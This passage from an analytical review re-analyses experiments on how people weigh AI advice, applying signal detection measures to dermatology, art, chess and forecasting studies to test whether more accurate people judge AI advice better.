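The trust hypothesis predicts that people who are more accurate alone will have a higher d′. Berger and colleagues estimated d′ and c separately for low, middle and high performers in the studies where the same people worked with and without advice. They found no systematic differences in d′ or c between high and low performers. Low performers would have benefited from accepting more advice, because the AI's accuracy exceeded theirs by a wider margin, but they did not consistently accept more.

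This is the closest thing to a direct test of the hypothesis, and it does not support it. But the test is weak, because the comparison is only visual, with no estimate of how large a difference the data could rule out. Some people are also among the high performers by luck, and they may easily give up a lucky guess when the AI disagrees. That would make the people who really are more accurate seem worse at judging AI advice than they are.

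The older experiment in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* grouped people by their unaided accuracy, and its results seem to support the hypothesis. The 58 participants, players of an online science game, watched videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or stalled. The next table converts the published agreement figures into rates for correct and wrong advice.

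| Group | Unaided accuracy | Agreed with correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers (16 people) | 51% | 77% | 36% |
| Middle performers (33) | 68% | 77% | 60% |
| High performers (9) | 88% | 91% | 80% |

The researchers concluded that highly proficient players could generally tell when to follow the AI. But they showed the advice together with the video, so they did not record players' answers before the players saw the advice. A player who is right 88% of the time and ignores the AI will still agree with 88% of its correct advice and reject 88% of its wrong advice. The highly proficient players were close to this, agreeing with 91% of the correct advice and rejecting 80% of the wrong advice, and their accuracy was 88% both with and without the AI.

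Players' unaided accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often the advice changed their answers, assuming they were equally accurate on videos the AI got right and wrong. By this estimate, low performers accepted about 54% of correct advice and 29% of wrong advice when it contradicted them, compared with 29% and 12% for middle performers and 22% and 9% for high performers. The ability to tell correct advice from wrong (d′) is about 0.6 in all three groups, while reluctance to accept advice (c) rises from 0.2 for low performers to 0.9 for middle performers and 1.0 for high performers. This suggests that the more accurate players were less willing to accept advice, but not better at judging it.

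The d′ estimate for the high performers is very uncertain. It would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 if they had agreed with correct advice on 67% of all videos instead of 68%. The experiment therefore shows only that the agreement rates are not good evidence of a difference in discernment between the three groups, not that their discernment was equal.

Another part of the same experiment shows how easily skill at the task can be mistaken for skill at judging advice. The researchers randomly assigned players to one of three versions of the AI, all 75% accurate but with different mixes of errors. Players were better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones. They rejected 68% of the AI's wrong advice when nine in ten of its errors were on flowing vessels, and 48% when nine in ten were on stalled vessels. Players who ignored the AI would have rejected about 75% and 58%, a gap of about 17 percentage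 points compared with the observed 20.

### Experts, novices and confidence

It is unclear whether professional experience can stand in for accuracy in predicting how well people judge AI advice. Berger and colleagues cite a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) for the view that less experienced people may find it harder to tell correct advice from wrong advice. In the dermatology experiment, more experienced doctors trusted the AI less. Through this lower trust, experience was associated with correcting fewer wrong answers after good advice and keeping more right answers after bad advice. In signal detection terms, this pattern reflects a higher c (less willingness to accept advice in general) but not clearly a higher d′ (better ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice).

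Experience was also a poor guide to accuracy. Before seeing the advice, doctors with up to five years of experience were right 63.5% of the time, and those with more were right 64.1% of the time. Their gains from the AI did not differ significantly either. Comparing doctors by experience therefore reveals very little about whether more accurate doctors are better at judging AI advice.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed the dermatology data together with data from a similar experiment in which 244 non-experts assigned pictures to art periods.

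| Participants | Corrected after right advice | Misled by wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, skin lesions | 10% | 15% |
| Non-experts, art | 31% | 33% |

The non-experts accepted far more advice, but neither group accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice. The two groups also did different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

People in the art experiment also seem to have differed more in their willingness to follow the AI's advice than in their discernment. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.31). If people had differed mainly in discernment, those who did better when the AI was wrong should also have done better when it was right. The correlation was weaker among the dermatologists.

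Confidence is another possible link between accuracy and reliance. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who were more confident in their own planning ability submitted plans less similar to the AI's. Such confidence would help accurate people avoid bad advice only if it rose when they were right, because even accurate people who are always confident will reject good advice along with bad.

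Teaching people to assess themselves better may not be enough to help them judge AI advice. Liu re-analysed an experiment on logical reasoning with 249 participants, some of whom had a tutorial that showed them how well they were doing. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14, but the tutorial made no clear difference to final accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong (a change of −1.4 percentage points, interval −8.9 to 6.0).

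### When the AI's accuracy changes

These comparisons are all between different people. Changing the AI's accuracy during a task shows whether the same people adjust. Liu re-analysed a 2022 chess experiment in which 100 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's advice. For some, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20% of the time for the last 10. For the others, the order was reversed.

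When the AI got worse, the share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five decisions, then rose to 33% over the last five. People's first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no similar drop. People had evidently learned to follow the AI while it was good and kept following it after it got worse. They had started to adjust by the end, but only about 8% of those with a high enough starting score regained 90% of it.

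The chess players became more accurate relative to the AI without immediately becoming better at judging its advice. This counts against the idea that higher relative accuracy automatically makes people better judges of advice. However, their relative accuracy changed suddenly, and they had only ten decisions in which to learn. The players also relied heavily on the AI, which counts against the idea that everyone clings to their own answers.

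People may also fail to adjust how much they rely on an algorithm from one case to the next. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Sometimes they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. An ideal forecaster would depart from the algorithm's prediction in those cases and otherwise stay close to it. Participants instead tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

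In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. Knowing what the algorithm had left out helped them see when their own information was worth adding. So how well people judge AI advice can depend on what they know about the AI as well as how good they are at the task.

### Whether a fixed habit is enough

The weighted-average model produced the synergy pattern without any difference in discernment, as long as the accuracy gaps were equal in size and people kept their own answer in more than half of disagreements. The pooled rates from Berger and colleagues imply that people did so in about 71% of disagreements.

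Both rows of the next table use the same acceptance rates, 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice. The top row uses the average accuracies in the ten datasets, and the bottom row swaps them.

| Stronger partner | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 69 | 77 | 73.5 | +4.5 | −3.5 |
| Human | 77 | 69 | 77.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With these observed rates, the team is again less accurate than a stronger AI, but it is slightly more accurate than either partner alone when the human is stronger.

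The size of the gain in the bottom row is a problem for this account. In the meta-analysis, when the human was better than the AI, the team beat the human alone by about 0.39 standard deviations, or 5.5 points if scores have a standard deviation of 14. To gain that much here, people would have to keep about 90% of their right answers, instead of 80%, and accept about 58% of the AI's correct advice, instead of 34%. A gain that large could come from accurate people being more discerning, from tasks where people can easily check the AI's answer, or from researchers tending to publish the experiments in which a weaker AI helped.

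The evidence therefore neither supports nor refutes the trust hypothesis. The hypothesis is not needed to explain why teams do worse than a more accurate AI, because people keeping their own answers too often is enough to explain it. It could still help explain why, when the human is more accurate than the AI, teams beat the human by more than a fixed habit would predict. The evidence is thinnest for these more accurate people, because few experiments have recorded first answers from participants who reliably outperform the AI.
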